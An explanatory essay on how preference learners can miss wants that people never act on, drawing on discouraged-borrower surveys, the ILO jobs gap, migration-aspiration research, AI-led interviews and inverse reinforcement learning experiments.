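A record of refused applications can miss many small firms that need finance. The Federal Reserve Banks surveyed 6,525 firms with 1 to 499 employees in autumn 2025. Thirteen per cent applied for finance and got none of it, while 15 per cent needed finance but did not apply. The latter group included 7 per cent that were averse to debt, 4 per cent that were discouraged, and 4 per cent with other reasons, such as the cost of credit or a confusing application process. The debt-averse firms are the hardest to classify because they need money, but some would presumably turn down a loan if a bank offered one. A learner should therefore not record all of them as wanting a loan. The survey used a convenience sample reached through business groups, so the percentages may not hold for US firms in general.

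### Do attempts fall as people expect to fail?

If people hold back because they expect to fail, attempts should be rarer where expectations are lower. National averages over time are a poor test of this. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the share of consumers who had applied for credit in the past year rose from 41.4 to 44.4 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Applications Hit 3-Year Peak as Banks Slash Rejection Rates*, and the rejection rate fell to 15.9 per cent. People seem to have applied more as their chances improved. But in 2024 the application rate rose by almost a percentage point even though rejections and discouragement also rose. In June 2026, people thought rejection was less likely for every type of credit, yet said they were less likely to apply for credit cards, car loans, higher card limits and refinancing.

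People's need for credit changes along with their chances of getting it, so a better test compares people who all want the same thing but rate their chances differently. Ladeira left out everyone who said they didn't need credit, and compared those who applied with those who were discouraged from applying. After controlling for income, age, debt and other differences, people who believed their credit score was low (under 620) were 28 percentage points more likely to be discouraged than people who believed it was fair (620 to 679). Those who believed it was above 760 were 22 points less likely. Finding the application process burdensome added about 5 points.

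Women and people who were not white were 2 to 3 points more likely to be discouraged, but the difference disappeared once Ladeira controlled for the credit score people thought they had. These groups may still face special obstacles. If discrimination or low income has damaged someone's credit score, or made her think it is low, the score she thinks she has already reflects that obstacle.

Equal rates of trying can also hide a problem. The Federal Reserve's *Credit*, which covers a separate survey of household finances in 2025, reports that Black and Hispanic adults applied for credit at similar rates to white and Asian adults. But lenders turned down 54 per cent of Black applicants or offered them less than they asked for, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Black applicants therefore had a 46 per cent chance of getting what they asked for, and white applicants more than 73 per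 cent. If both groups knew their odds and found applying equally burdensome, the attempt threshold would be about 1.6 times as high for Black adults. They would have to want credit more for the same share to apply, and those who didn't apply could still want it quite badly. Otherwise, Black adults must overestimate their chances or find applying less burdensome. An auditor who saw only the similar application rates would have no reason to investigate these explanations.

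### Few attempts and few failures

Failures can become less common because a larger share of attempts succeed or because fewer people try. To tell which, an auditor needs to know both attempts per person and failures per attempt, which multiply to give failures per person.

In October 2025, the New York Fed's survey recorded a credit application rate of 41.4 per cent and a record rejection rate of 24.8 per cent, so about 10.3 per cent of all respondents had been rejected. By February 2026, the application rate had risen to 44.4 per cent and the rejection rate had fallen to 15.9 per cent, which put the share rejected at about 7.1 per cent. Failures fell while attempts rose, and the most likely explanation is that lenders had become more willing to lend.

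The Federal Reserve's household survey shows the opposite pattern. Only 33 per cent of adults applied for credit in 2025, the lowest share since the question was introduced in 2015. A third of applicants were refused or given less than they wanted, the same proportion as in 2024. With a smaller share of adults applying and the same failure rate, a lender would have recorded fewer disappointed customers even though nobody's chances had improved. The fall in applications may be harmless if, for example, households wanted to borrow less. But the share of adults who were very confident of getting a credit card had fallen from 65 per cent in 2021 to 61 per cent, which is enough to justify asking people who didn't apply why they stayed away.

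The two surveys differ on how common applications were, perhaps partly because the New York Fed asks about five specific products, including limit increases on existing cards. Someone who tapped a button to raise her limit may not think of it as applying for credit. An auditor should therefore compare attempts only within one survey or one log, and check that the definition of an attempt hasn't changed.

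When a survey measures discouragement directly, we can estimate how much of the problem the failure data capture. In 2024, 42.1 per cent of the New York Fed's respondents applied for credit and lenders rejected 21.0 per cent of those applicants, or 8.8 per cent of the whole sample. Another 6.0 per cent were discouraged, meaning they didn't apply because they expected to be rejected. If nobody belongs to both groups, records of rejection cover about 60 per cent of the people in the two groups combined.

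### Are the people who try unusually determined?

When the attempt threshold is high, only people with the strongest wants try. An auditor cannot see V, but can look for signs of it: how often people try again after a refusal, how far they travel, what they give up, and what they say is at stake.

The Federal Reserve's figures on "buy now, pay later" plans, which split the price of a purchase into a few instalments, include one such sign. Poorer users had more at stake on average. Among users with family incomes under $25,000, 40 per cent said they used a plan mainly because they could not otherwise afford the purchase. Among those with incomes of $100,000 or more, 15 per cent said so, and the most common reason was wanting to spread out payments.

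That alone doesn't show that other poor people wanted to use these plans and held back. Poorer people may have more at stake in every purchase, whether or not anything stops them from trying. The weakest wants among those who tried are better evidence of holding back than the average. In the earlier example of two groups with identical wants, the lowest V among those who tried was 20 where the odds were good and 80 where they were poor. A group with strong needs and easy access would have a high average too, but some of its members would still try on a whim, which almost no one facing a high threshold would do.

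For loans, this means looking at the smallest and least urgent requests. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 37 per cent of the firms that applied for finance wanted $50,000 or less. If a bank found that small requests were common in most districts but almost absent in one, it could reasonably suspect that people there were applying only when they had to. It would also need to rule out simpler explanations, such as the district having only large firms.

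### Are people wrong about their chances?

People with low expectations may be right that a real obstacle stands in their way, or they may be mistaken and missing something they could have had. Someone who wants to help them needs to know whether to remove an obstacle or correct a belief.

Comparing beliefs with results over time gives a first indication of where people have stopped trying. AFSA's *Credit Access Concerns Persist* (2026), from a trade association of lenders, reports that in February 2026 people thought rejection had become more likely for credit cards, car loans, mortgages and refinancing, although rejections had fallen for every major type of credit. Four months later, expected rejection fell too. This pattern would appear if people were slow to learn that their chances had improved. However, subtracting the actual rate from the expected one would be wrong, because the expected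 rate includes guesses by people who never apply, whose chances may really be worse.

Trade press reports sometimes fail to distinguish people who have given up on getting something from people who don't want it. PYMNTS's *Fed Data Finds Consumers Want More Credit but Not More Cards* reports that 43 per cent of people without an active credit card have never applied for one, and presents this as a sign that people screen themselves out. Some of them surely do, but others may prefer to pay with cash, and the figure includes both.

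Ladeira studied individuals' beliefs using 25,752 responses from about 12,000 household heads between 2014 and 2021. Seventeen per cent of respondents had not checked their credit score or report in the previous two years. Discouraged borrowers were about 7 percentage points more likely than applicants to have gone that long without checking. Even discouraged borrowers who looked creditworthy were about 6 points more likely to have done so than similar applicants whom lenders had approved.

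A small number of discouraged borrowers also gave their chance of approval as a percentage. The median answer was 10 per cent, and a tenth of them put it at 50 per cent or more, so "expects a rejection" covers a wide range of beliefs. The attempt threshold is ten times the cost of applying at a 10 per cent chance, but only twice the cost at 50 per cent. A person who sees a 50 per cent chance and still doesn't apply must either find applying very costly or not want the loan much. Separating people with such different expectations requires a survey question with a numerical answer rather than a box to tick.

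In April 2020, the three main US credit bureaus began offering free credit reports weekly instead of yearly. Ladeira compared people who had neither a college degree nor strong numeracy with everyone else. The share of the first group whose credit information was over two years old fell by 10 percentage points relative to the others, or about half its earlier level. The pandemic began at almost the same time and could have given people other reasons to check, though Ladeira found no sign that those more exposed to its economic effects checked more. The result covers only whether people checked their credit records and doesn't show that any of them went on to apply for a loan.

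### Would lenders have approved them?

To find out how many discouraged borrowers were too pessimistic, Ladeira needed to know what would have happened if they had applied. Ladeira estimated this by fitting a statistical model to data on people who did apply for credit cards or higher card limits, up to February 2020. The model predicts approval from income, age, debt, missed payments, home ownership and similar facts. It leaves out people's beliefs about their own credit scores, since a lender wouldn't see those. To test the model, Ladeira repeatedly fitted it on half of the applicants and tried it on the other half. Given one approved applicant and one rejected applicant, it gave the approved one a higher chance of approval 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

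Ladeira then applied the model to discouraged borrowers. Lenders had rejected about 20 per cent of applications, so Ladeira set the cutoff at the 20th percentile of predicted approval, which was a 71 per cent chance. Forty-four per cent of discouraged borrowers were above it. Suppose one of them has a 71 per cent chance of approval but thinks it is 10 per cent, and applying would take $20 worth of time and effort. She applies only if the card is worth more than $200 to her, but if she knew her true chance, she would apply for a card worth about $28. Ladeira roughly estimates that US card debt would be 2.7 per cent higher if everyone above the cutoff had applied.

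The estimate assumes that lenders would treat a discouraged borrower like an applicant who looks the same in the data. This may be too optimistic, because people often know things about themselves that a survey doesn't record. Someone who has just lost a job or owes money to a relative has good reason to expect a refusal, but the model doesn't include these facts. When Ladeira added whether a person had reached the limit on an existing card, the share above the line fell to roughly 40 per cent. Other missing facts could lower it further.

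In another respect the 44 per cent may be too low as an estimate of how many applications lenders would have accepted, because it counts only people above the line. Lenders would probably accept someone with a predicted chance of 65 per cent, who falls below it. If those above the line had an average chance of 85 per cent and those below it 55 per cent, lenders would have approved 68 per cent of all discouraged borrowers. Those two averages are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on where the line is.

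Ladeira presents this result as a departure from Jappelli's 1990 finding that lenders would have refused most discouraged borrowers. But 56 per cent of the discouraged are below the line in Ladeira's own estimate, so the two results are closer than they sound. They also cover different periods and kinds of credit. Neither gives a reason to doubt that discouraged borrowers want credit, though the results differ on how many would have received it if they had applied.

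A designer can use the same method for other goods, such as college places or specialist appointments, if there are records of who applied and who succeeded. It works best when many applicants resemble the people who didn't apply. If nobody in a village has ever applied, the model's predictions for that village are based only on people who live under other conditions.

### Observers share the blind spot

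Many preference learners rely on human judges, who look at a record of behaviour and say what they think the person wanted. The maze experiments showed that people are good at this when the record includes an attempt. When it doesn't, they base their answer on what was possible.

A 2024 experiment used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so some goals are impossible from the start. Observers who had seen no actions favoured the goal that could be solved (61 per cent). That is a reasonable guess about what a player will try to do, but an unreliable one about what someone wants, because a thing doesn't become less desirable when it becomes impossible to get. Some players recognised that a goal was impossible before they moved, which left the observer with nothing to work from.

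People do make some allowance for how hard it is to try. In six studies with 1,554 participants, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that forgoing something was a stronger signal of low desire when taking it would have been socially easy. A guest who leaves a biscuit on a plate that everyone is sharing probably doesn't want it, but one who doesn't ask the host to open a new packet may still want a biscuit very much. This fits the threshold rule, under which inaction is weaker evidence of indifference when trying is harder.

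But an observer can allow only for obstacles he knows about. Anyone at the table can see that asking for a new packet would be awkward. A data labeller in another country may not know that a trip to the bank costs a shopkeeper a morning's takings, or that a woman's family would object to her borrowing in her own name. If he assumes that applying for a loan is easy, he will conclude that people who don't apply don't want one, and a system trained on his labels will learn to do the same. Telling labellers what an attempt would have involved is a simple precaution, and including some cases where the true want is known would show whether it helps.

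### What people don't ask an AI assistant

An AI assistant's logs contain only the requests that users thought worth making, even though users can ask for anything in their own words. This matters little for quick questions. If a user needs half a minute to type a question and thinks there is a one in ten chance of a useful reply, she will ask whenever the answer is worth more than five minutes of her time. But suppose she wants help with a dispute with her landlord, and would need 45 minutes to gather the papers, explain the case and check the reply. If she thinks the chance of useful help is one in four, she will ask only if that help is worth more than three hours of her time. The logs therefore probably understate the demand for long tasks that take a lot of preparation, especially among people who doubt that the assistant can do them.

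Some people never appear in the logs. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 46 per cent of small firms used AI, and a third had no plans to. More than half of those without plans said AI was not applicable to their business, and 30 per cent said they preferred not to use it. "Not applicable" is as ambiguous as a missing loan application. A roofing company may have no task that AI could help with, or it may have one without its owner knowing that AI could do it.

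Even the firms that use AI may have wants that don't show up in their requests. Eighty-three per cent of them used it for writing or marketing, 61 per cent for individual productivity and 51 per cent for planning or analysis. Many owners might rather have help with their taxes but not ask for it because they don't trust the answers, and 46 per cent of the firms using AI named accuracy as a challenge. A developer who saw only the requests couldn't distinguish these owners from ones who mostly want help with writing.

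The checks from consumer credit also work for AI assistants, with small changes. A developer can ask a sample of users how likely they think the assistant is to succeed at various tasks, and see whether they request the tasks they expect it to fail at less often than their circumstances would suggest. For tasks that few people request, the developer can look at how hard those few try, such as how many times they rephrase a request after a bad answer. The developer can also measure how often the current system succeeds at a task and compare that with users' estimates. Since AI systems improve quickly, someone who gave up on a task after a poor answer a year ago may be relying on outdated information, like a borrower who hasn't checked her credit score since 2023.

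Users who gave up after one failed request are the easiest to find, because that request is on record. A developer can search for people who asked for something once, got a bad answer, and never asked again but kept using the assistant for other things. Small firms follow the same pattern with loans, and some of those discouraged from applying said they expected a refusal because a lender had turned them down before. The search will miss anyone who thought the task was hopeless from the start, because they never asked.

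Ratings of the assistant's answers can miss these wants too, because they can also depend on what a user believes about its abilities. Suppose a lawyer wants a draft that cites previous cases, but believes that the assistant makes citations up. Offered one draft with citations and one without, she may choose the second because it needs less checking. A preference learner that assumes she judged only the content will infer that she dislikes citations and train the assistant to leave them out. She will then have no chance to discover that its citations have become reliable.

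## Asking people what they want

A preference learner can ask people what they want when they have made no attempt to get it. Their answers are stated aspirations, a term that covers anything people say they want, hope for or would choose. An interviewer can ask the second shopkeeper how much a loan would be worth to her and, separately, how likely she thinks the bank is to approve one. Her failure to apply doesn't reveal either one separately. But her answers might change with the wording of the questions, and she doesn't have to give up a morning's takings to answer, as she would to apply.

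### People who want a job but are not looking for one

Official unemployment figures leave out people who want a job but haven't recently looked for one, much as a bank's file of rejected applications leaves out people who want a loan but never applied. A person without a job counts as unemployed only if she has recently looked for one and could start at very short notice, typically within a week (Gomis, Carrillo and colleagues, 2023, *New data shine light on gender gaps in the labour market*). The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, therefore also estimates the "jobs gap", the number of people who want a job and don't have one. The ILO's *Technical annex* (2024) sorts these people by whether they looked for work and whether they were available.

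| Group | Looked for work | Available to start | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | Yes | Yes | 186 million |
| Unavailable jobseekers | Yes | Not yet, but soon | Part of 137 million |
| Available potential jobseekers | No | Yes | Part of 137 million |
| Willing non-jobseekers | No | No | 79 million |

The total for 2024 was 402 million. According to a summary of the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025), the 137 million are mainly discouraged workers, and the 79 million have obligations, such as care, that make it hard for them to take a job. UN DESA's *Economic recovery is losing steam, new ILO report says* gives the same numbers but describes the 137 million as temporarily unavailable and the 79 million as discouraged. UN DESA appears to have swapped the labels, because discouraged workers are available for work and the ILO's definitions place them among the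 137 million.

A learner that counted failed job searches would find the 186 million unemployed, who are 46 per cent of the people who want work and have none. It would also find the unavailable jobseekers among the 137 million. If more than half of that group are discouraged workers, who don't search, then fewer than 69 million of them looked for a job, and the learner would find less than about 63 per cent of the total. The unemployed share is unlikely to have changed much since. Altiorem's *World of work series*, which summarises the ILO's latest report, gives projections for 2026 of 408 million people in the jobs gap and 185.8 million unemployed.

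Counting only people who search for work misses more women than men. Gomis and colleagues report that in 2022, 52 per cent of the men in the jobs gap were unemployed, but only 35 per cent of the women. About a third of the women were neither looking nor available. Women do more unpaid care work, which leaves them less time to search, and they often can't arrange for someone else to take over within a week. In low-income countries, 24.9 per cent of the women who had or wanted a job were without one, compared with 16.6 per cent of the men. This difference hardly showed in unemployment rates, which ranged only from 4.3 to 6.2 per cent across both sexes and all levels of national income.

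The jobs gap is an imperfect measure of wants. The ILO uses statistical models to fill in countries that have no data. The total also combines people who would take any job with people who would take only a good one, because people who say they want to work don't say at what wage.

### Wanting to leave and being able to

Migration researchers have thought harder than most about how to ask what people want separately from whether they can get it. In *Migration in the age of involuntary immobility*, Carling (2002) studied Cape Verde, an island country off West Africa where many people wished to emigrate but couldn't. He proposed analysing migration in two steps. A person has a migration aspiration if she believes that leaving would be better than staying, and she has the ability to migrate if she can overcome the obstacles. People with both leave. People with only the aspiration are involuntarily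 immobile. Carling classes everyone who prefers to stay as a voluntary non-migrant, including those who could not have left.

In this model, aspirations depend on a person's own characteristics and on how people around her think about emigration. Ability depends on the route, so someone who can't get a visa may still be able to pay for a place on a smuggler's boat.

*Revisiting aspiration and ability in international migration* (Carling and Schewel, 2018) uses Mexico to show why wanting to emigrate and managing to do so need separate measurements. People in rural areas are more likely than city dwellers to want to emigrate, but those who want to are less likely to manage it. A researcher who looked only at who left could not separate these two opposing differences.

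Aspiration corresponds roughly to V, the value of the want, but ability differs from the expected chance of success. The original model assumed that anyone who wanted to migrate and hadn't done so was unable to, so it would misclassify people who could have left but wrongly thought they couldn't. These people resemble the discouraged borrowers whom lenders would probably have approved.

The best-known data come from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people whether they would "ideally", if they had the opportunity, like to move permanently to another country or prefer to stay. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent said they would like to move, 4 per cent planned to do so within a year, and 1 per cent were preparing, for example by applying for a visa. If everyone who was preparing also wanted to go, a record of preparations would include only about one in 32 of the people who wanted to leave.

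Carling and Schewel doubt that the 32 per cent measures one clear thing. Gallup asks about an ideal situation without saying how it differs from the real one. It also asks about moving "permanently", so a refugee who hopes to return home one day should answer no, even if she badly wants to leave. EUMAGINE, a four-country survey whose question allowed for coming back, consistently found higher shares of people wanting to leave, though the countries ranked in the same order.

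People may also be judging different things when they answer. Some compare two places. Others think of emigration as a project that their community admires, or of the person they would become by emigrating. Carling and Schewel think that only people with firm convictions answer predictably, while many others' answers could change with the wording and the setting.

### Choosing the question

Carling (2019), in *Measuring migration aspirations and related concepts*, reviewed questions from 57 surveys and tried several of them on 30 passers-by in Cape Verde, recording the full answers. With questions that began "if you could choose," Carling meant people to imagine that nothing stopped them from leaving, but some unexpectedly imagined that they no longer had a reason to leave. One answered, "If I could choose, I would stay here, in my island," and added that there was no work there. An interviewer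 would have recorded that this person preferred to stay, even though their circumstances were pushing them to leave.

Another question was whether people would go to Europe or stay if someone gave them the papers to live and work there. More than three quarters gave a clear answer. Carling recommends precise conditions of this kind because they make it clearer which constraint has been removed. But in some of the EUMAGINE countries, many people who would have preferred to stay said they would use the papers, apparently because such chances were rare and coveted. An official predicting how many people would use a visa needs the answer about papers, while someone who could create jobs at home also needs to know how many would rather stay.

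Asking people what they expect gives a more realistic answer, but that answer depends on both what they want and how likely they think they are to get it. Researchers studying rural youth in Iceland asked about both expectations and preferences, which identified a group who expected to stay but would rather have left. Carling asked about expectations first, reasoning that people who had just described what they wanted might feel like failures if they then had to say they didn't expect to get it.

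Plans are closer to behaviour. A study of more than 160 countries found that a 1 per cent rise in the number of people planning to move between two countries was associated with a 0.75 per cent rise in actual migration. The relationship was weaker in developing countries, where more people lack the means to carry out their plans. Plans are the worst choice for finding wants people never tried to act on, because people seldom plan what they think is impossible. People can also plan things they don't want. *Migration Aspirations and Intentions* (2022), which surveyed language learners and students in several countries, identified people who intended to emigrate permanently although they didn't aspire to. The mismatch was mainly due to family among women, and to work and studies among men.

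The results of Carling's test supported asking whether people had thought seriously about leaving in the past year. Two thirds said yes, a third said no, and few answers were unclear, perhaps because the question is about something that did or didn't happen. The question also picks up wishes that come and go. But people may never think seriously about something they dismiss as unrealistic, so where constraints are severe, a "no" is weak evidence that someone doesn't want to leave.

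None of these questions measures how much someone wants a thing, but a trade-off can. The interviewer could ask the second shopkeeper to choose between a loan that the bank has already approved and various sums of cash. If she would take the loan over $100 but prefer $150 to the loan, her V is between 100 and 150. Dollars are a poor unit for comparing her with a richer person, because $100 means more to someone who has little. Hours of work may be fairer.

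In a short interview, the interviewer might first ask the shopkeeper how likely she thinks the bank would be to approve her. The interviewer would then ask whether she would take $1,000 for a year at 10 per cent if the bank had already approved it, or carry on without it. Next, the interviewer would ask about the trade-off, and then whether she had seriously considered a loan in the past year. If she says she can't decide, the interviewer should record that as an answer. Carling found that such people were often neither ready to go nor determined to stay, so an analyst who discarded them as missing data would leave out a real group.

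### Letting people answer in their own words

A questionnaire can find only the wants its designer thought to ask about, just as the goal-inference algorithms that choose from a fixed list can find only the goals on that list. Open interviews avoid this limit, but skilled interviewers are expensive. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried using AI as the interviewer.

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems interview 571 people in Germany about migration policy, by voice or text, and then gave them every migration question from a national election survey. The interviews brought out considerations that the questionnaire missed, and groups with similar attitude scores thought about migration in very different ways. This matters for a preference learner because two people can want the same thing for different purposes. A shopkeeper who wants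 a loan to replace a freezer might be just as happy with a cheap second-hand freezer, but someone who wants a loan to open another shop would not.

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) covers wants that university students had not acted on. The researchers randomly assigned students to a text interview with either a trained human or a small AI model, and analysed 41 interviews. Half of the interview guide covered a time when the student needed help with their studies but didn't ask for it. The researchers had also planned to ask about help that students requested and didn't get, but dropped this because the human interviewers rarely reached it in their half-hour slots.

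The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and drew out roughly 65 per cent more text per interview. Guven and colleagues found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they couldn't rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. In a pilot of the *AInterviewer* platform (2026), also on students seeking help, human-led interviews averaged 3.8 for specificity and AI-led ones 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither comparison used expert interviewers. Wuttke and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts still got richer material than AI did.

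Anyone who uses an AI interviewer should test it and then keep the version fixed. Guven and colleagues threw out four interviews from the first day because their system repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages. In pretests, Wuttke and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5, but they switched back because GPT-5 asked too many follow-up questions and lost focus. If a developer updates the interviewer during a study, a change in the answers may come from the update rather than from what people want.

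Open questions also have a weakness, since people mention what comes to mind. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses answers to a survey that asked people to describe, in their own words, how an AI model should behave. It treats the brief replies as "top of mind" preferences, influenced by recent media and by how familiar people were with AI. Someone who has given up on something may be especially unlikely to think of it. An interviewer can start with an open question to find wants that nobody listed, then ask about particular things the person left out.

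An AI system can also choose its follow-up questions to test a guess about what someone likes. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent interviews a person about their taste in images while another analyses the answers, forms hypotheses and chooses what to explore next. An assistant's developer could use a similar system to ask users about tasks they had stopped requesting. These interviews would still miss people who couldn't take part online.

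### Wishes that cost nothing

Gallup found that 29 per cent of people in the United Kingdom would ideally like to emigrate, compared with 21 per cent in Afghanistan. Yet the share making preparations was three times as high in Afghanistan. Carling and Schewel suggest that many of the British answers were non-committal reactions to the question rather than firm ambitions. A learner that took the percentages at face value would conclude that the unmet want to emigrate was greater in the United Kingdom.

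One remedy is to count only wishes that come with plans or preparations. This works for comparing people with similar chances, but where chances are poor it excludes the people a learner is looking for. As Carling points out, someone who desperately wants to leave has little to gain from applying for a visa if she is certain it will be refused.

A better check is whether the person's answers fit together. Suppose the second shopkeeper says that applying would cost her $10 and that she has a one in 20 chance of approval, so her attempt threshold is $200. If the trade-off questions put her V between $100 and $150, it makes sense that she hasn't applied. If she says she would turn down $500 in cash for an approved loan, then by the threshold rule she should have applied already. She may be exaggerating, or the true cost may include something she didn't mention, such as embarrassment if the bank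 turns her down, so the interviewer should ask. The researcher can also give the answers real consequences by announcing that a few people, chosen at random, will get what they picked.

### Pleasing the interviewer

Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Carling warns that people who have hardly thought about living abroad may say yes to "Would you like to live abroad someday?" Most of the migration questions in the 57 surveys were only about leaving. The simplest remedy is to ask people whether they would rather leave or stay.

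If a survey needs yes-or-no questions, a researcher can measure the bias towards saying yes by asking half the sample whether they would like to leave and the other half whether they would like to stay. Suppose 48 per cent say yes to leaving and 72 per cent say yes to staying. These add up to 120 per cent, so about 20 per cent of people would say yes to either question. Removing them leaves 28 of the remaining 80 points for leaving, so 35 per cent of the people who answered according to their preference want to leave. The calculation assumes that the two halves are alike and that everyone else prefers one option.

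Carling trusts comparisons between people more than totals, because a bias that raises everyone's figures equally doesn't affect the comparisons. This doesn't hold if the bias differs between groups. Poor households may be more eager to agree than rich ones if they think the interviewer's organisation might hand out aid, so an auditor should estimate acquiescence separately for each group.

### Hiding a forbidden want

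A woman who wants a job may tell an interviewer that she doesn't if her family would object to her taking one. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes definitions in which a private preference is what someone would express without social pressure and a public preference is what she conveys to others. She falsifies her preference when she chooses to convey one that differs from her private preference. A learner that treats her answer as true will make a worse mistake than one that observed only her inaction, because it will count her denial as direct evidence that she doesn't want a job.

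Social pressure can also make a want look more common than it is. Carling and Schewel cite research describing emigration as almost obligatory for young men in Senegal. In such a place, a man might hide his wish to stay at home, and survey totals alone can't show how many men do this.

Privacy is the first remedy. In a trial in rural Ethiopia discussed below, researchers interviewed husbands and wives separately, usually at the same time and with different interviewers. AI interviewers may also help. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewing, reports early evidence that most people are at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a human, particularly about sensitive subjects, but calls for more research. People who feel comfortable may still not answer honestly, and a written chat on a shared phone may be less private than a conversation. Guven and colleagues ran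 their model on a local server so that students' answers didn't go to an outside company.

A list experiment lets people reveal a want without admitting to it individually. A researcher gives 500 women a list of four ordinary wishes and asks each woman only how many of them she has. Another 500 women get the same list plus "a job outside the home". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 per cent of the women want a job. The method estimates only the share of the group that wants one, and the estimate is imprecise. If each woman's count typically differs from the average by about one wish, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points. A woman who has all five wishes also reveals that she wants a job, so the researcher should include at least one wish that few people share.

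### Aspirations that poverty has lowered

Poverty can limit what people think to hope for, so someone who answers honestly may still leave out things she would value. The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai describes a "capacity to aspire", which people develop by trying out possible futures and learning how one step leads to another. Poor people get fewer chances to practise this and may know few people like themselves who have done well.

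The economists Patricio Dalton, Sayantan Ghosal and Anandi Mani have modelled how this could happen. They assume that high aspirations encourage effort and that the results of effort then raise or lower aspirations. In their model, both rich and poor people overlook the second effect and treat their aspirations as fixed when deciding how hard to try. This mistake hurts the poor more because they face outside obstacles that reduce what they gain from the same effort. They can end up with low effort and low aspirations even though they would be better off with more of both. In this case, poverty causes low aspirations, which also help to prolong it.

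Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray assume that people base their aspirations on the incomes they see around them. Suppose a farmer would get extra satisfaction worth 30 from reaching her target income. If reaching it takes a net sacrifice of 20, she will make that sacrifice. If she starts comparing herself with much richer people, her target rises, and if the sacrifice rises to 50, the target no longer motivates her. So moderate aspirations encourage investment, while very high ones can lead to frustration. For a preference learner, this means that two farmers with the same tastes may state different aspirations because they have different neighbours.

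In *The Future in Mind*, Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2014) tested whether showing people new possibilities would change their aspirations and behaviour. They made documentaries about people from poor Ethiopian communities who had succeeded in farming or business without help from the government or charities. They randomly invited some household heads and their spouses to watch the documentaries and others to watch an Ethiopian entertainment programme. A third group only answered the surveys. The trial covered 2,112 people from 1,152 households in 64 villages in Doba, a remote district where no household in the study owned a television. Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2026) published the five-year results under the same title.

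The researchers asked people what income, assets and schooling for their children they hoped to achieve in their lifetime, and what they expected to achieve in ten years. Answers rose somewhat straight after the screening and after six months, though these estimates were noisy. After five years, when the team traced 96 per cent of the households, people invited to the documentaries had clearly higher aspirations and expectations than either of the other groups. The entertainment programme had no effect, so the outing itself did not cause the increase.

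Behaviour also changed, so people were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. After six months, the households invited to the documentaries were saving more and investing more in education. After five years, they worked about an extra hour a day on their farms and spent roughly 36 per cent more on their children's schooling. Twice as many of the children who were of school age at the time of the screening had completed primary school. The households' durable goods were worth 29 per cent more, and they reported 1.5 fewer weeks of food insecurity a year, although their consumption spending did not change. Bernard and colleagues found no sign of the frustration that some theories predict.

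The effects may be smaller elsewhere. Bernard and colleagues chose Doba because it was so isolated that a single screening would be memorable. They also describe the short-run results of other programmes to raise aspirations as mixed.

The trial doesn't show whether the documentaries uncovered wants that people already had, gave them new ones, or made old ones seem achievable. The researchers found no change in beliefs about the returns to farming technology. Six months after the screening, people believed more strongly that they controlled their own lives. This effect was gone after five years, but the higher aspirations remained. The explanations are harder to separate because the survey asked what people "hope to achieve", which depends on both what they want and what they think they can get. A learner that relied on the parents' answers from before the screening could easily have underestimated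 how much schooling they would later pay for.

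## Watching what people do when a constraint is removed

The documentaries in Ethiopia changed what people had seen but left prices, roads and schools as they were. Removing a constraint does the reverse, as when a bank drops a fee, a government repeals a ban, or an employer lets people work from home. If people want the same things before and after, any change in what they do comes from the removal, and a preference learner can infer the strength of the want from the size of the change.

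Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds of trying (the logarithm of the share who try divided by the share who don't) equal β(pV − c). Suppose β is 0.2, the bank approves one application in eight, and 38 per cent of a group of similar shopkeepers apply. The log-odds are about −0.5, so pV − c must be −2.5. A loan worth $60 to them and an application cost of $10 would fit, but so would a loan worth nothing and a cost of $2.50. If the bank then starts approving half of all applications and 98 per cent of the shopkeepers apply, the log-odds rise to about 4. The increase of 4.5 equals 0.2 × 0.375 × V, so V is $60 and c is $10.

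This works only if the shopkeepers know that their chances have changed. If nobody told them, 38 per cent would still apply. A learner that put the new approval rate into the formula would find that a fourfold improvement in their chances had no effect on applications, and would infer that the loan was worth nothing to them.

### What two environments can identify

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what a learner can find out by choosing the environments in which it watches someone act. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it when that adds no steps. Either preference produces the same behaviour until the experimenter moves the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route reveals that it values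 y. In another, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent goes to y, which shows roughly how much it values y relative to x.

Experiments can't remove all ambiguity about an agent's rewards. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change what the agent does in any environment. Amin and Singh regard this as a matter of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. A learner also can't rule out that the reward is zero everywhere, because that fits any behaviour.

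A learner with complete control over the environment can discover the rest quickly. With 1,000 states, the learner pairs them and lets the agent choose within each pair. Each round of choices halves the candidates for the best state, so the learner finds the best state in ten experiments and the worst in ten more. In every other state, the learner offers a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. After seven rounds, the learner knows the value of every state to within a hundredth of the difference between worst and best. The total is 27 experiments, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

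Nobody can rebuild a shopkeeper's world 27 times, so Amin and Singh also simulated a weaker experimenter who could only add or remove walls on a ten-by-ten grid. The best of the many single-maze methods they tried still had an average maximum error of more than 5, when the best square was worth 10.

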